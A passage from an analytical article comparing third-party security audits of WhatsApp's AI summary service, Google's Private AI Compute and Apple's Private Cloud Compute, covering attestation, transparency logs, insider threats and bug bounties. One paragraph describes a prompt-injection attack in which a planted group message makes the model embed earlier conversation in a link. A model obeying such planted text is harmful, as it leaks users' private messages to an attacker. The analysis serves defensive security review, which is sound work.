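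NCC also confirmed that the service is stateless, meaning it keeps no user data after returning the summary. Each session uses temporary encryption keys, so an intruder who breaks in later cannot decrypt earlier traffic. The reviewers also examined purpose limitation, the assurance that nobody can extract the data for another use. They found no way around the protections in the source code, though they recommended several minor improvements.

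NCC confirmed from the code that the software hides messages from Meta. It considered hardware attacks infeasible "as long as transparency logs include device IDs", so that only chips belonging to Meta would be accepted. When NCC retested on 11 April, Meta had planned this measure but not built it, so NCC's favourable privacy verdict relied on a fix it had not seen.

In NCC's view, non-targetability, the assurance that an attacker cannot single out one user, holds if Meta does not collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that both companies' contracts are with Meta and give them no obligations to WhatsApp's users. Users ultimately depend on the damage these companies' reputations would suffer if somebody discovered their part in an attack.

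Meta's sixth assurance, enforceable guarantees, requires that any departure from the promised protections stop data from reaching the service. NCC concluded that the design can achieve this if AMD's and NVIDIA's hardware, which was outside the review, works correctly. It added that the technology is fairly new and has "an imperfect track record".

The service fell short on verifiable transparency, which means that independent researchers should be able to check Meta's claims. NCC wrote that full verification would require open source code for every file and program, all of it covered by attestation. It said its own access was enough to establish high confidence. Other researchers don't have that access, so they have to rely on NCC for part of the result.

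In its summary, NCC credits Meta with ambitious targets and a large investment, but does not conclude that the service is secure overall. CyberInsider went further than NCC did, describing the report as affirming that the system "is secure, but not without caveats".

### Signatures described as inclusion proofs

According to Meta's design documents, the phone checks an "inclusion proof" for the software it connects to. Bakos Lang and colleagues objected that Meta's system did not meet the established definition of this term.

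An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to a particular public log. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, represents the whole log. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. The phone combines these with the entry's own hash, recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. Two people with the same root know they are looking at the same log.

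In Meta's system, Cloudflare signed a statement containing the software's hash, and the phone checked the signature. A valid signature proves that Cloudflare approved the hash, but not that the hash appears in the list researchers see or that Cloudflare has never removed an entry.

Trail of Bits described the same weakness in its finding 27. Yet in their summary, Hess and colleagues say they validated that approved code must be registered with "a public append-only ledger", which finding 27 contradicts. NCC's description is more accurate, which matters to clients because a company that says "inclusion proof" is claiming a mathematical guarantee.

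NCC also proposed that Meta deposit copies of the language models and their standing instructions, which it keeps private, with a third party. If somebody later raised a concern, investigators could then establish exactly what had been running.

### Flaws that both firms reported

Neither firm published a list matching its findings to the other's. Comparing the technical descriptions gives seven pairs of findings, with both findings in each pair describing the same weakness. In the table, "high difficulty" and "low exploitability" both mean that an attack would be hard.

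| Weakness | Trail of Bits: severity / difficulty | NCC: overall risk | NCC: impact / exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone gets the relay encryption key from Meta | Medium / medium | Medium | Medium / medium |
| Phone does not compare patch level with chip certificate | High / high | Low | High / low |
| Phone accepts any genuine AMD chip | High / medium | Low | High / low |
| CVM reads an unmeasured configuration file | High / medium | Low | Low / low |
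| Phone ignores which log a proof comes from | High / medium | Low | High / undetermined |
| Log proofs do not expire | Informational / not rated | Medium | High / low |
| Message length is visible | Low / high | Informational | Low / low |

NCC traced the configuration file, tw_start_main, through Meta's build scripts and listed the 11 variables that Meta's script writes into it, including network addresses and port numbers. It concluded that someone could change these settings undetected, and rated both impact and exploitability low.

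Trail of Bits found that a hostile host could add other variables to the file, including one that led to full control of the CVM. The list of 11 names existed only in a script on the host's side, and nothing in the CVM enforced it. Both firms noticed that the file was unmeasured, but only Trail of Bits identified the worst consequence, which justified the high rating. Meta's fix blocked both attacks, and each firm confirmed this separately.

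Both firms traced the patch-level problem to the same missing comparison in the same source file, and they recommended the same remedy. Both thought a successful attack would be serious but hard to carry out. Even so, one firm rated the problem's severity as high and the other rated it as low.

The two reviews assumed different attackers when they assessed chip identity. NCC noted that AMD keeps the secret from which it derives each chip's attestation key, so a key could leak from AMD as well as from a chip in a laboratory. AMD also has no way to revoke an individual chip's certificate. But phones encrypt their requests for Meta's gateway, and a stolen attestation key would not let an outsider remove that encryption. NCC concluded that the attacker would also have to break into Meta's systems, and rated exploitability low. In Trail of Bits' scenario, the attacker is a Meta engineer who can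 place a machine behind the gateway, where that encryption has already been removed. This scenario is the relevant one because the service promises protection from Meta's own staff.

The firms also differed on the fix. NCC expected Meta to record its chips in a log and have phones check each chip against it, and wrote that this would fully address the finding. Hess and colleagues reviewed what Meta had built by late May. They described a log of chip certificates but mentioned no check by the phone, and considered the issue only partly resolved.

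NCC rated the missing expiry of log proofs as more serious than Trail of Bits did. It reasoned that an attacker could keep running an old CVM image with a known flaw, and that a corrective app update might take three months to reach users' phones. It also noted that a CVM cannot rely on its own clock to check the date, because the hypervisor controls that clock. Meta's fix has the CVM compare its clock with the time in the phone's request and use the later of the two. Trail of Bits rated the issue informational, perhaps because the service had not launched and no old images were in public use. On 10 April, NCC found a validity period of 90 days. Trail of Bits later recorded three weeks for CVM images, so Meta seems to have shortened the period in between.

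NCC illustrated the problem of the unchecked log with a hypothetical future Meta service that handles only public data and therefore records every request. An attacker could redirect private messages to it, and the phone would accept the connection because the service had a valid proof. Trail of Bits also mentioned that one service could be confused with another, but it based its high rating on a simpler attack that used Meta's poorly guarded test logs. NCC tested the fix and concluded that it effectively stopped this confusion. Trail of Bits agreed that the fix dealt with the most serious part of the problem, but it still saw a risk that a CVM could be connected to the wrong type of trusted CVM.

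The firms agreed fully only on the relay key, which both rated medium. Meta now distributes that key through Fastly. They nearly agreed on message length. Both suggested Padmé, which pads messages to a limited set of sizes and, according to NCC, adds about 12 per cent to the data on average. NCC also noticed that the size of the phone's opening message can reveal which version of an encryption library the phone uses.

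### What the severity labels measure

Trail of Bits rates the severity of a successful attack's consequences separately from the attack's difficulty. NCC combines impact, difficulty and other factors into an overall risk rating, which serves as a recommended priority for repair. A flaw that is disastrous but hard to exploit therefore tends to rank high with Trail of Bits and low with NCC, as happened with the patch level. Trail of Bits' severity is better compared with NCC's impact rating. On that basis, the firms agree on the patch level, the chip identity, the unchecked log and the relay key, but still disagree about the configuration file.

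Even within one firm, the combined risk rating is partly a matter of judgement. NCC gave six findings a high impact and low exploitability, but rated the missing expiry date medium risk and the other five low. Its definition of medium risk includes "a difficult to exploit threat of large-scale breach", which also seems to fit the patch-level flaw.

Neither scale suits this kind of system very well. Trail of Bits' definition of high difficulty includes attacks that require privileged access, and NCC also treats the need for such access as making an attack harder. That makes sense for an ordinary company that wants to keep strangers out, but in confidential inference the expected attackers include the operator's own engineers, who already have privileged access. A low rating may therefore mean only that the attack requires an insider.

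### Conflicting accounts of the same system

The reports contradict each other on a few points about how the system worked. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe GPU attestation as a working part of the service, in which the CVM uses NVIDIA's software to verify the chip. Their only finding on the subject was that Meta's diagrams omitted the network connections to NVIDIA's servers. They rated it informational and marked it as fixed once a draft white paper mentioned NVIDIA's verification service. But Trail of Bits found in February that the CVMs neither produced nor checked any GPU attestation. NCC may have been describing the design, or the version after Meta's repair. Either way, a client with only NCC's report would not have learned that the check had ever been missing.

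The two reviews also differ on the model weights. NCC considered whether Meta could swap the model for a malicious one, and wrote that the CVM would detect the change at startup and stop it. When Trail of Bits tested an altered file, the file failed the check but the service still started. The fault lay in how the operating system linked one service to another, so someone reading the code could easily think the check worked.

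NCC also accepted a fix that was probably too weak. Each CVM generated a new key pair every five minutes but issued each one a certificate valid for a year, so a thief could have used a stolen key for months. Meta cut the validity to ten minutes, and NCC marked the finding as fixed. But the CVM signs this certificate itself, and the attestation covers the key but not the certificate's dates. A thief could therefore have used the stolen key to sign a new certificate with later dates and attached the same attestation. Trail of Bits had asked for every attestation to include a random number from the phone, which does stop the attack.

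The firms also gave different weight to containers. NCC had found that the main program in the CVM ran with full administrator rights, and it accepted the new container around that program as a suitable alternative to reducing those rights. Meta then cited the container when it declined to fix two other findings, which concerned libraries without standard protections against memory errors and a file system that an intruder could modify. Trail of Bits had warned that a malicious program might escape from its container. Meta's responses to three of NCC's findings therefore depend at least partly on a barrier that Trail of Bits advised it not to trust too far.

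### Flaws that only NCC reported

Fourteen of NCC's findings have no close counterpart in Trail of Bits' report. The most surprising concerns the proof from Cloudflare's log. The phone's software verified the proof if the server sent one, but otherwise noted its absence and continued. An insider could therefore have run a modified CVM and left out the proof. A comment in the code marked this exception for removal, and Meta's developers had removed it by 10 April. It is unclear whether Meta had closed the gap before Trail of Bits read the code or Trail of Bits overlooked it.

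NCC rated this flaw low. Trail of Bits rated the test-log flaw high, which would have let an insider do much the same thing with slightly more effort. If Trail of Bits had reported the missing proof, it would presumably have rated that flaw high too.

NCC also found that the CVM activated any network card the hypervisor offered it. The card received no IP address, but a malicious program inside the CVM could still have used it to send data out in raw network packets. Meta blocked the creation of such cards. Trail of Bits had reported a related issue with other channels between the host and the CVM, but not this one.

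Two of the findings concern the log filter. Meta's documentation required the filter to discard any line containing characters outside the basic English set, because such a line might include a user's text, but the code did not do this. Developers could also mark a line as safe with a tag, and the filter looked for the tag anywhere in the line. If the approved tag had been ALLOWED_TAG, a line marked DEFINITELY_NOT_ALLOWED_TAG would have passed. Meta's actual tags had square brackets that prevented this, but nothing enforced the brackets until NCC reported the problem.

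The attack in the prompt-injection finding requires no access to Meta's systems. Someone who joins a WhatsApp group cannot see earlier messages, but they could post a message instructing the model to include a link in its summary, with parts of the earlier conversation written into the web address. If another member asked for a summary and tapped the link, their phone would send those parts to the attacker's server. Attestation, encryption and the log would all have worked correctly. Meta fixed this by stopping the app from turning web addresses in summaries into links.

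### An estimate of the flaws that neither firm found

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and count the marked ones. If a third of the second batch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a third of all the fish.

Software engineers have applied the same reasoning to reviews. Trail of Bits made 28 findings and NCC made 21, and seven of NCC's, or a third, were also on Trail of Bits' list. If Trail of Bits had caught a third of all the flaws, there would be 28 × 3 = 84. This simple calculation tends to overestimate when the numbers are small, and a formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman corrects for that:

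N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of findings in the two reviews, m is the number of findings that match, and N is the estimated total number of flaws. This gives N = 29 × 22 / 8 − 1 = 78.75, or about 79. The firms reported 28 + 21 − 7 = 42 distinct flaws, so about 37 would remain unreported.

The number of matches depends heavily on how strictly a match is defined. A strict reader might drop the configuration file and the chip identity because the firms described different attacks in those two cases, leaving five. A generous reader might add three looser pairs, for a total of ten: the long-lived certificate with the replay of old attestations, the network cards with other unnecessary channels, and the missing proof with the check that failed without stopping the service.

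| Matches | Distinct flaws reported | Estimated total | Estimated number still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 105 | 61 |
| 7 | 42 | 79 | 37 |
| 10 | 39 | 57 | 18 |

Chance adds further uncertainty. With seven matches, the standard error is about 18, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 43 to 114, even if the method's assumptions hold.

The method's assumptions do not hold here. It assumes that both reviewers searched the same population, but their scopes differed and Meta was changing the code throughout. Trail of Bits could not have matched NCC's prompt-injection finding, because its review excluded that subject. Differences in scope reduce the number of matches and so make the estimate too high. The method also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, two competent firms will both find the obvious flaws, which increases the number of matches and makes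 the estimate too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

The estimate also depends on how each firm divided its observations into findings. NCC put dozens of kernel settings into one finding, while Trail of Bits gave a single group of processor protections its own finding. NCC discussed the lack of reproducible builds and of a Merkle tree in a general chapter, without numbering them, while Trail of Bits counted each as a finding. If NCC had numbered them too, it would have had 23 findings and nine matches, and the estimate would have fallen from 79 to 69 without any change in what the firms knew. Some findings, such as a gap in a diagram, are hardly flaws. The figure of 79 therefore illustrates the reasoning and is not a reliable count of the flaws in WhatsApp's service.

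Four of the eight flaws that Trail of Bits rated high have no close match among NCC's numbered findings, although NCC spent nearly twice as long on its review. NCC in turn reported a way to bypass the log check that does not appear in Trail of Bits' report. A client with only one of the reports would have been unaware of serious problems, and a third competent firm would probably have found more.

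## NCC Group's review of Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. The service lets a phone use Google's large Gemini models in the cloud, and is meant to keep the user's data as private as if it were processed on the phone. Google hired NCC Group to review the service; NCC Group also reviewed WhatsApp's summary service that year. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the system protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google as a company could still access their data.

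### Central authorisation

The phone encrypts a request and sends it to a frontend server. The frontend passes it to an orchestration pipeline, which picks a machine to run the model. That machine uses tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs. Another group of servers then checks the response for violations of Google's policies and for copyrighted material.

All these servers except the TPU machines run in TEEs on AMD processors. Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened" platform for the TPU machines, with protections comparable to a TEE's. According to the brief, the machines run only attested software and nobody can open a command shell on them. The model processes the user's data unencrypted on these machines.

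In Google's design, other Google systems check the servers' attestation, whereas WhatsApp's app itself checks the attestation of the first server that can read its messages. The phone has a built-in public key for the service, and the matching private key is in Keystore, an internal system that holds keys and uses them on behalf of other programs. Keystore uses the private key for a frontend server only if the server presents a signed token from Borg Prime, the system that manages all tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after it has verified the server's attestation. The servers behind the frontend also use Borg Prime's tokens to identify each other.

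The phone therefore verifies only that the server can use the right key. It relies on Google's internal systems for everything else, including which software the server runs. One page of Google's brief says that the phone and the frontend attest to each other, but a later page matches NCC's account and calls the attestation "internal-facing".

### What the 100 person-days covered

NCC Group assigned ten consultants, who worked remotely for a total of 100 person-days. They spent 21 person-days on the architecture in April and May 2025, then 20 on encryption and attestation and 44 on selected components between June and September. The other 15 were spent on the public summary, so the examination itself took 85, compared with 115 for the whole WhatsApp review.

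The selected components were the frontend's source code, the relay that hides users' internet addresses, the transparency log, crash handling, administrators' access rights, and the rules on which other Google services the servers may contact. The review excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform and the phone apps. It also excluded the implementation of ALTS, the protocol that encrypts connections between Google's servers, although the consultants checked that the servers use ALTS correctly.

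These exclusions leave large parts of the system unexamined. They include the AMD platform, which isolates the frontend and the pipeline from Google's administrators, and the phone app, which decides what to send and which key to trust. The TPU platform was in scope for the architecture review, but NCC did not examine it in detail. Borg Prime and Keystore are not on the list of reviewed components, though every check in the system depends on them.

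### What the consultants took on trust

An operating system can save a crashed program's memory to a file called a core dump, which helps developers find the fault. A dump from one of these servers could contain users' prompts, so Google had disabled core dumps. Anderson and colleagues lacked the permissions to check this themselves, so Google's staff shared a screen, crashed three programs and showed that none produced a dump. This is reasonable evidence of how those programs normally behave, but Google controlled the demonstration.

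The screenshare revealed another possible leak in Google's crash tool, which showed developers a program's error output. That output could include a user's text if the program wrote it there. Google later replied that its systems tag all processing of user data and remove everything except pre-written text from the resulting log messages, but conceded that this redaction could contain bugs. The consultants quoted the reply but did not test the redaction.

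Google's documentation also states that only the frontend, the pipeline and the model server handle raw user data. The consultants could not feasibly confirm that no other program receives any. They do not explain how this statement is consistent with the safety filter reading every response. A response may be as sensitive as the request, for example when it summarises someone's email.

The consultants did what they call a "light-touch" review of the rules on outgoing connections. They went through more than 370 services that the three programs may contact and judged from each service's description whether it might affect privacy. Some of the links to these descriptions were broken. Google says the rules reduce accidental leaks but would not stop a malicious program, which could ignore them.

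The report is inconsistent about how thoroughly NCC Group reviewed the selected components. The chapter on them first claims full coverage but later describes the transparency log review as not exhaustive. It also says that determining whether the administrators' access rules are sufficient would take significant further effort.

### Eleven findings, none retested

Anderson and colleagues list 11 findings, of which they rate three medium, four low and four informational.

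| Finding | Possible effect | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited message queues | Attacker overloads a program | Medium |
| No limit on attestation data | Attacker exhausts a program's memory | Medium |
| Timing side channel | Google insider identifies a user | Medium |
| Incorrect documentation of functions | Developers misuse the library | Low |
| No full protocol transcript | Attacks on the connection protocol | Low |
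| Fragile checks of Android device keys | Server may accept invalid keys | Low |
| Malicious app uses up a phone's certificate quota | User loses access | Low |
| Google and a relay company collude | They link requests to users | Informational |
| Stolen manufacturer certificates | Abuse of the service, or lockout of real phones | Informational |
| Extraction of a phone's device keys | Unlimited use of the service | Informational |
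| Crash tool shows program output | Developers see logged text | Informational |

Every finding has the status "Reported", which means only that NCC had told Google about it. NCC retested Meta's repairs to the WhatsApp service, but for Private AI Compute a client has only Google's statements that it was working on the problems. The executive summary also misleadingly describes the overall risk of the denial-of-service problems as low, although NCC rated two of them medium in the table.

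The review also includes observations that are not numbered findings. One concerns Oak Session, the open-source library that handles the phone's connection. Its function for confirming that the attestation belongs to the current connection reported success if no attestation had succeeded, because it had nothing to check. The consultants said this should not happen in normal use, but recommended that the function return a failure instead. They also noted that the system does not pad messages, so an observer can see their length. NCC had counted the same weakness as a finding in its WhatsApp review, so the totals of the two reviews are not directly comparable.

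### How timing could identify a user

Google has to block abusive traffic without learning who sent which prompt. The phone first identifies itself to an issuance server, using a certificate its manufacturer built in. It then creates a random token and disguises it mathematically, and the server signs the disguised version. When the phone removes the disguise, it has a valid signature on a token the server has never seen. It presents this token to a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which forwards the encrypted traffic to Google. The phone then repeats the token exchange, this time with a value taken from the new session.

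Google cannot match the token to the phone mathematically, but it can compare times. An identified phone contacts the issuance server, and an anonymous request reaches the inference server shortly afterwards. Each step of the connection narrows the period in which that phone's request can arrive. An insider who sees both servers' records has 500 candidates if 500 phones complete the steps in that period, but knows who sent the request if only one phone does.

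Unusual habits make the matching easier. Anderson and colleagues' examples are a user who regularly uploads large documents and one who always sends two requests together. They call timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system, because a lone insider could in principle exploit it and Google would be unlikely to notice. They rate exploitability low, since the insider would need a privileged position in the network and the volume of traffic hides individual users. In its reply, Google also cited the volume of traffic and called the risk theoretical. Traffic hides users less well at quiet times or when their habits are unusual.

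### The missing transcript

In many secure protocols, both sides keep a transcript, usually a running hash of every message they sent and received. They compare transcripts before exchanging any private data. If someone in the middle changed, removed or reordered a message, the transcripts won't match and the connection fails.

Oak Session did not record and verify a complete transcript. It builds on Noise, a framework for encrypted connections that hashes the messages of its own handshake, but Oak Session exchanges attestation data unencrypted before that handshake. The likely danger is that an attacker could tamper with this exchange unnoticed, though Anderson and colleagues say only that the gap "may result in various protocol attacks". They rate the overall risk low and the exploitability undetermined, and say that Google was designing a fix.

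### The power that Google keeps

NCC's main conclusion is that user data could reach outsiders, or be processed in ways the user did not ask for, only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it. In the scenario Anderson and colleagues describe, Google would make Borg Prime issue a token to an altered frontend server that copied each prompt to another system. Keystore would accept the token, and the phone would find the right key and connect as usual. The relay would still make it hard to pick out one person's requests, but nothing would protect their contents.

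This verdict covers one rogue employee and the whole company, but not a group of colluding employees. Anderson and colleagues say that the procedures around Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPUs stop a single insider from compromising those components. They do not say how many colluding employees could do so, and their list of what they reviewed does not include those procedures. Google goes further and says it designed the system to withstand "any single or coordinated insider access". NCC's report supports that claim for the relay, which hides users' identities even from colluding insiders, but not for the contents of users' requests.

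Anderson and colleagues consider Google's power unavoidable. An AI model has to run on a chip, which processes the data unencrypted, and whoever designs the chip could add a hidden channel that leaks the data. Computing on encrypted data would prevent this, as would splitting the work among several companies so that none could read the data alone. But the consultants say these techniques can so far handle only simple tasks, such as creating a digital signature, and estimate that AI inference is millions to billions of times more demanding. Belfort's Bel-0 has since run a small model this way, but far too slowly for a service like Google's.

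Second, the consultants argue that Google might as well authorise its servers centrally, since it has this power anyway. Borg Prime also lets Google use its existing security procedures. They add that they know of no "commercially reasonable" safeguard that Google failed to adopt.

The argument about chips is sound, but it does not justify central authorisation. To leak data through a chip, Google would have to change the design, manufacture the new version and install it in its data centres, and the altered chips would remain as evidence. A false token requires only a software change, and Google could issue one for an hour and then withdraw it. Probably no one outside the company would find out. A court could also order Google to issue a false token much more easily than to make a new chip.

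In their discussion of the relay, Anderson and colleagues consider a court order that forces Google and Cloudflare or Fastly to cooperate. They expect Google's plans to prove which programs are running would make even this cooperation detectable. The same evidence would help expose a false token, so Google's power to act in secret results partly from the design.

### Services whose clients check the server

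According to jer and extro, Sol pbc's service runs on servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the user's own software checks the chips' evidence. Sol pbc therefore neither makes the chips nor owns the machines, and it cannot quietly change what users' software accepts. The service shows that the approach works, but it does not show that it works at Google's scale, because Sol pbc's model is small enough to run on many home computers.

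Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a closer comparison. SecurityWeek reports that Apple has published the source code that verifies its servers' attestations and the code that enforces transparency on users' devices. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the service, introduced in 2024, now also runs on Google's cloud. Google Cloud says that this version uses Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's own Titan security chip, with jointly developed open-source software on the host machines. Google can therefore host such a service in its own data centres. Apple's example suggests that Google's design lacked at least one reasonable safeguard, although adopting a similar approach might have required Google to change much of its infrastructure.

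Direct checks still leave the client dependent on whoever makes and prepares the hardware. Apple commissioned an outside examination of its controls over the system that provisions its servers, a stage that a phone cannot observe. Direct checks also don't guarantee that the software is free of flaws. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes attacks in November on services that clients could verify directly. In one of them, the attacker used flaws that volunteer reviewers had missed.

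Google's transparency log did not let outsiders make such checks in 2025. Google published hashes of its server programs before using them, but according to Anderson and colleagues, only Google and auditors it gave internal access to could verify the running system. Google's instructions for auditors also did not explain how to confirm that the signing keys were genuine, so auditors following them would have approved software signed with an attacker's key. The consultants could not tell whether the log covered all configuration files with security settings. An unrecorded file of this kind had led to one of the most serious flaws in the WhatsApp service.

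### Can a paid reviewer be independent?

Google paid for the review, wrote the request for proposals for the code audit, supplied the documents and answered the consultants' questions in a dedicated chat. NCC gave Google its detailed findings in private reports. The public document summarises those findings and includes a section in which Google comments on them and presents its plans.

NCC Group has a commercial interest in keeping Google as a client. It reviewed Confidential Space, a Google cloud product for isolated computing, in 2022 and found no vulnerabilities in the components it examined. It tested the product again in spring 2025, around the time the Private AI Compute review began. Its published work also includes a 2024 review of part of Google's advertising technology and several reviews for WhatsApp since 2021.

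In an earlier report on how Google protects the encryption keys of a cloud storage product, NCC Group (2024) says it left out some details at Google's request, to protect Google's intellectual property. NCC's report on Private AI Compute contains no such statement, but it gives less detail than Trail of Bits' WhatsApp report, which explains every finding. For the finding about incorrect documentation, NCC's public summary gives little more than a title and a rating. The summary defines separate scales for impact and exploitability, but its table gives only the combined risk.

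The main argument for this arrangement is that nobody could do the work without Google's cooperation. Much of the software is proprietary, and the consultants needed Google's help even to navigate it. They acknowledge that they knew little about Google's internal configurations and security processes. A researcher without Google's permission could have studied the open-source session library but not the frontend's code or the access rules.

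A firm like NCC also has a reputation to protect. Clients value its reports because outsiders trust them, and a whitewash would damage that trust if a serious flaw later became public. The report states that Google could override the protections, that outsiders could not verify the system, and that NCC used a screenshare instead of direct access, all of which Google might have preferred to leave out. NCC also rated the risk of timing attacks higher than Google's description of them as theoretical would suggest.

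These published limitations are good evidence that NCC did not simply write what Google wanted. They are less reassuring about the review's scope. A client has no need to soften findings about the phone apps or the AMD platform if nobody examines them, and a truthful report can still leave out the weakest part of a system. The limitations also help only people who read the report. Google told the public that an external auditor had "validated" that the design meets strict privacy and security guidelines, but omitted the conditions that Anderson and colleagues attached to their favourable opinion of the design.

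### Google's promises by late 2026

In 2025 Google promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers and confirm that it listed only approved programs. It also promised to commission more audits, make more of its code and binaries available for inspection, and extend its bug bounty programme to Private AI Compute.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) reported some progress. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that Google released a revised design description, the results of an independent audit, and a public log of its server programs meant to reveal tampering. Phones "will be able to" verify the software before sending personal data, which would close the main gap in the 2025 design. The wording describes a future function, so phones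 may not make this check yet.

It is harder to tell whether Google has kept its promise of further audits, because Pogorelec does not name the auditor or say whether the audit is newer than NCC's. She reports that Google invited privacy experts to examine the architecture and the verification protocols, but she does not mention rewards. On this evidence, Google has partly delivered outside inspection and may have delivered another audit, but it has not shown that its bounty programme covers the service.

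Verification is also becoming more important because Google plans to store a permanent memory for each user, encrypted with keys held only on the user's devices. At the time of NCC's review, the service erased all context after each task, so an attacker could not obtain past data. Under the new design, a server's TEE will temporarily decrypt the memory to use it. If Google authorised an altered server, that server could then copy the stored history as well as the current request. NCC also found that Google could not tell whether two prompts came from the same person. Permanent memory may make this harder to maintain, because the service has to find the right person's data each time.

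In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported that Google's new system for confidential inference combines the company's latest TPUs with AMD processors. NCC's published review covers neither this hardware nor the planned memory.

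## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: publishing the software for outsiders to inspect

Meta and Google each paid a security firm to examine their service and publish the results. Apple relies mainly on publishing the server software for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), giving researchers tools to run it, and paying for the flaws they find. PCC handles requests to Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, when they are too demanding for a phone or a Mac.

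### How the log restricts the servers

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements. A server must keep no user data after it answers a request, and technical means must enforce this and the other guarantees. Administrators must have no special access to a running server, and an attacker must not be able to single out a user. The fifth requirement, "verifiable transparency", is that outside researchers must be able to check these guarantees and confirm that the software they inspected is the software that handles real requests.

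The original PCC servers, which Apple calls nodes, use Apple's own chips. The WhatsApp service has to protect a CVM from the host machine. A PCC node instead runs a single cut-down operating system related to iOS and macOS, and its attestation covers all the code. The Secure Enclave, a security processor also found in iPhones, protects the decryption keys and loads a list of permitted programs, and nobody can change that list while the node runs. Apple left out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging. The node also changes its data volume's encryption key at every restart, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

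Apple records the measurements of each production release in an append-only transparency log. Before sending a request, the user's device obtains a short list of available nodes and checks their attestations against the log. It then encrypts the request so that only nodes whose measurements appear in the log can decrypt it.

As with WhatsApp, a release can be in the log before outsiders can inspect it. Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of its log entry or when the related software updates come out, whichever is sooner. Apple could not quietly withdraw a bad release in the meantime, because removing the entry would leave evidence.

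### What a researcher can do on a Mac

In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced a detailed security guide, some source code and a Virtual Research Environment. The environment's tools list the releases in the log, check that the log is consistent, and download the binaries. A researcher can compare these binaries with the logged measurements and then start the release in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory.

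The software runs there as it does on a real node, apart from the kernel and the boot process. Researchers can send it requests, attach a debugger and modify programs. They could, for example, put an unusual phrase in a prompt and then search the logs and the disk for it.

The source code covers several components that matter for privacy, including the code that creates and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces the log check, and the filter for logs leaving a node. Apple's licence limits how researchers may use this code. The images also contain the bootloader and the Secure Enclave's firmware in unencrypted form, a first for an Apple platform.

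Researchers still cannot enter the data centres or watch other people's requests. The virtual machine runs demonstration models, and its Secure Enclave is simulated, so it cannot reveal a fault in the real chip. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that where Apple has not released the source, researchers must work from binaries without symbols, the names that help identify functions. The builds, like WhatsApp's images, are not reproducible.

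Apple also makes the chips and certifies them. Trail of Bits objected early on, in *PCC* (2024), that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. If Apple wanted to deceive its users, it could certify a machine that reported an approved measurement while running different software, and nobody would discover this by studying the published software.

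Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it and activating a tamper switch. In the data centre, several Apple teams check the server again while an observer from outside the company monitors them. The server receives the certificate that users' devices require only after this check. These steps should stop a thief in the supply chain and would make tampering difficult for a few dishonest employees. They offer less protection against Apple itself, which runs the process and issues the certificates.

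The only commissioned examination of PCC that appears to be public covers this provisioning process. Apple lists four SOC 3 reports, a type of compliance report meant for general publication, for 12-month periods ending between July 2025 and April 2026. Each covers the controls for provisioning nodes, verifying them afterwards and protecting the information in them. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services. Apple also gave unnamed outside auditors early access to its research tools in 2024, but none seems to have published a review of the software.

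### What the bounty pays for

Apple currently offers these maximum rewards for flaws in PCC:

| Type of attack | Result the researcher must demonstrate | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Running unsigned code with any privileges | $1,000,000 |
| Remote | Access to a user's request, or sensitive information about requests, outside the protected system | $250,000 |
| From a privileged network position | Access to a user's request or other sensitive information about the user, outside the protected system | $150,000 |
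| From a privileged network position | Running unattested code | $100,000 |
| Deployment or configuration error | Accidental or unexpected disclosure of data | $50,000 |

Apple's rewards for PCC attacks have not changed since 2024, when Apple described them as comparable to its iOS rewards. In October 2025, Apple doubled its top reward for attacks on devices to $2 million, so the top PCC reward is now half that amount. Apple also offers much less for PCC attacks that start from a privileged network position. That makes sense if the rewards reflect difficulty, but it gives little weight to attacks by Apple's own staff.

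Apple rewards only the first complete report of a flaw, and theoretical problems do not qualify. The researcher must supply a reliable way to reproduce the flaw, show that it poses a realistic threat to users, and keep it secret until Apple releases a fix.

Google's rewards are much smaller than Apple's. According to Expert Insights' *Bug Hunters Could Earn Up To $5M With Apple's New Security Bounty*, the AI bounty Google launched in October 2025 pays up to $30,000, and Google has yet to show that its promised extension to Private AI Compute is in force. Meta planned to combine a bounty with published software for the WhatsApp service, as Apple does, but it now offers the server images only to researchers it considers eligible, whereas anyone with a suitable Mac can download Apple's. This difference in access probably matters more than the size of the reward, because researchers can find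 few flaws in software they can't obtain.

### A flaw in the start-up program

Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, used the research environment to find a serious flaw, registered as CVE-2026-20685. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains how the flaw worked.

Darwin-init, the first program to run on a starting node, has full administrator's rights. It reads a configuration, downloads the packages that make up the system, unpacks and installs them, and restarts the node into normal operation. It checks the first four bytes of each download to determine how to unpack it. Tar archives, a common format, have their identifying mark at byte 257, so darwin-init failed to recognise them and used a general-purpose routine to unpack them.

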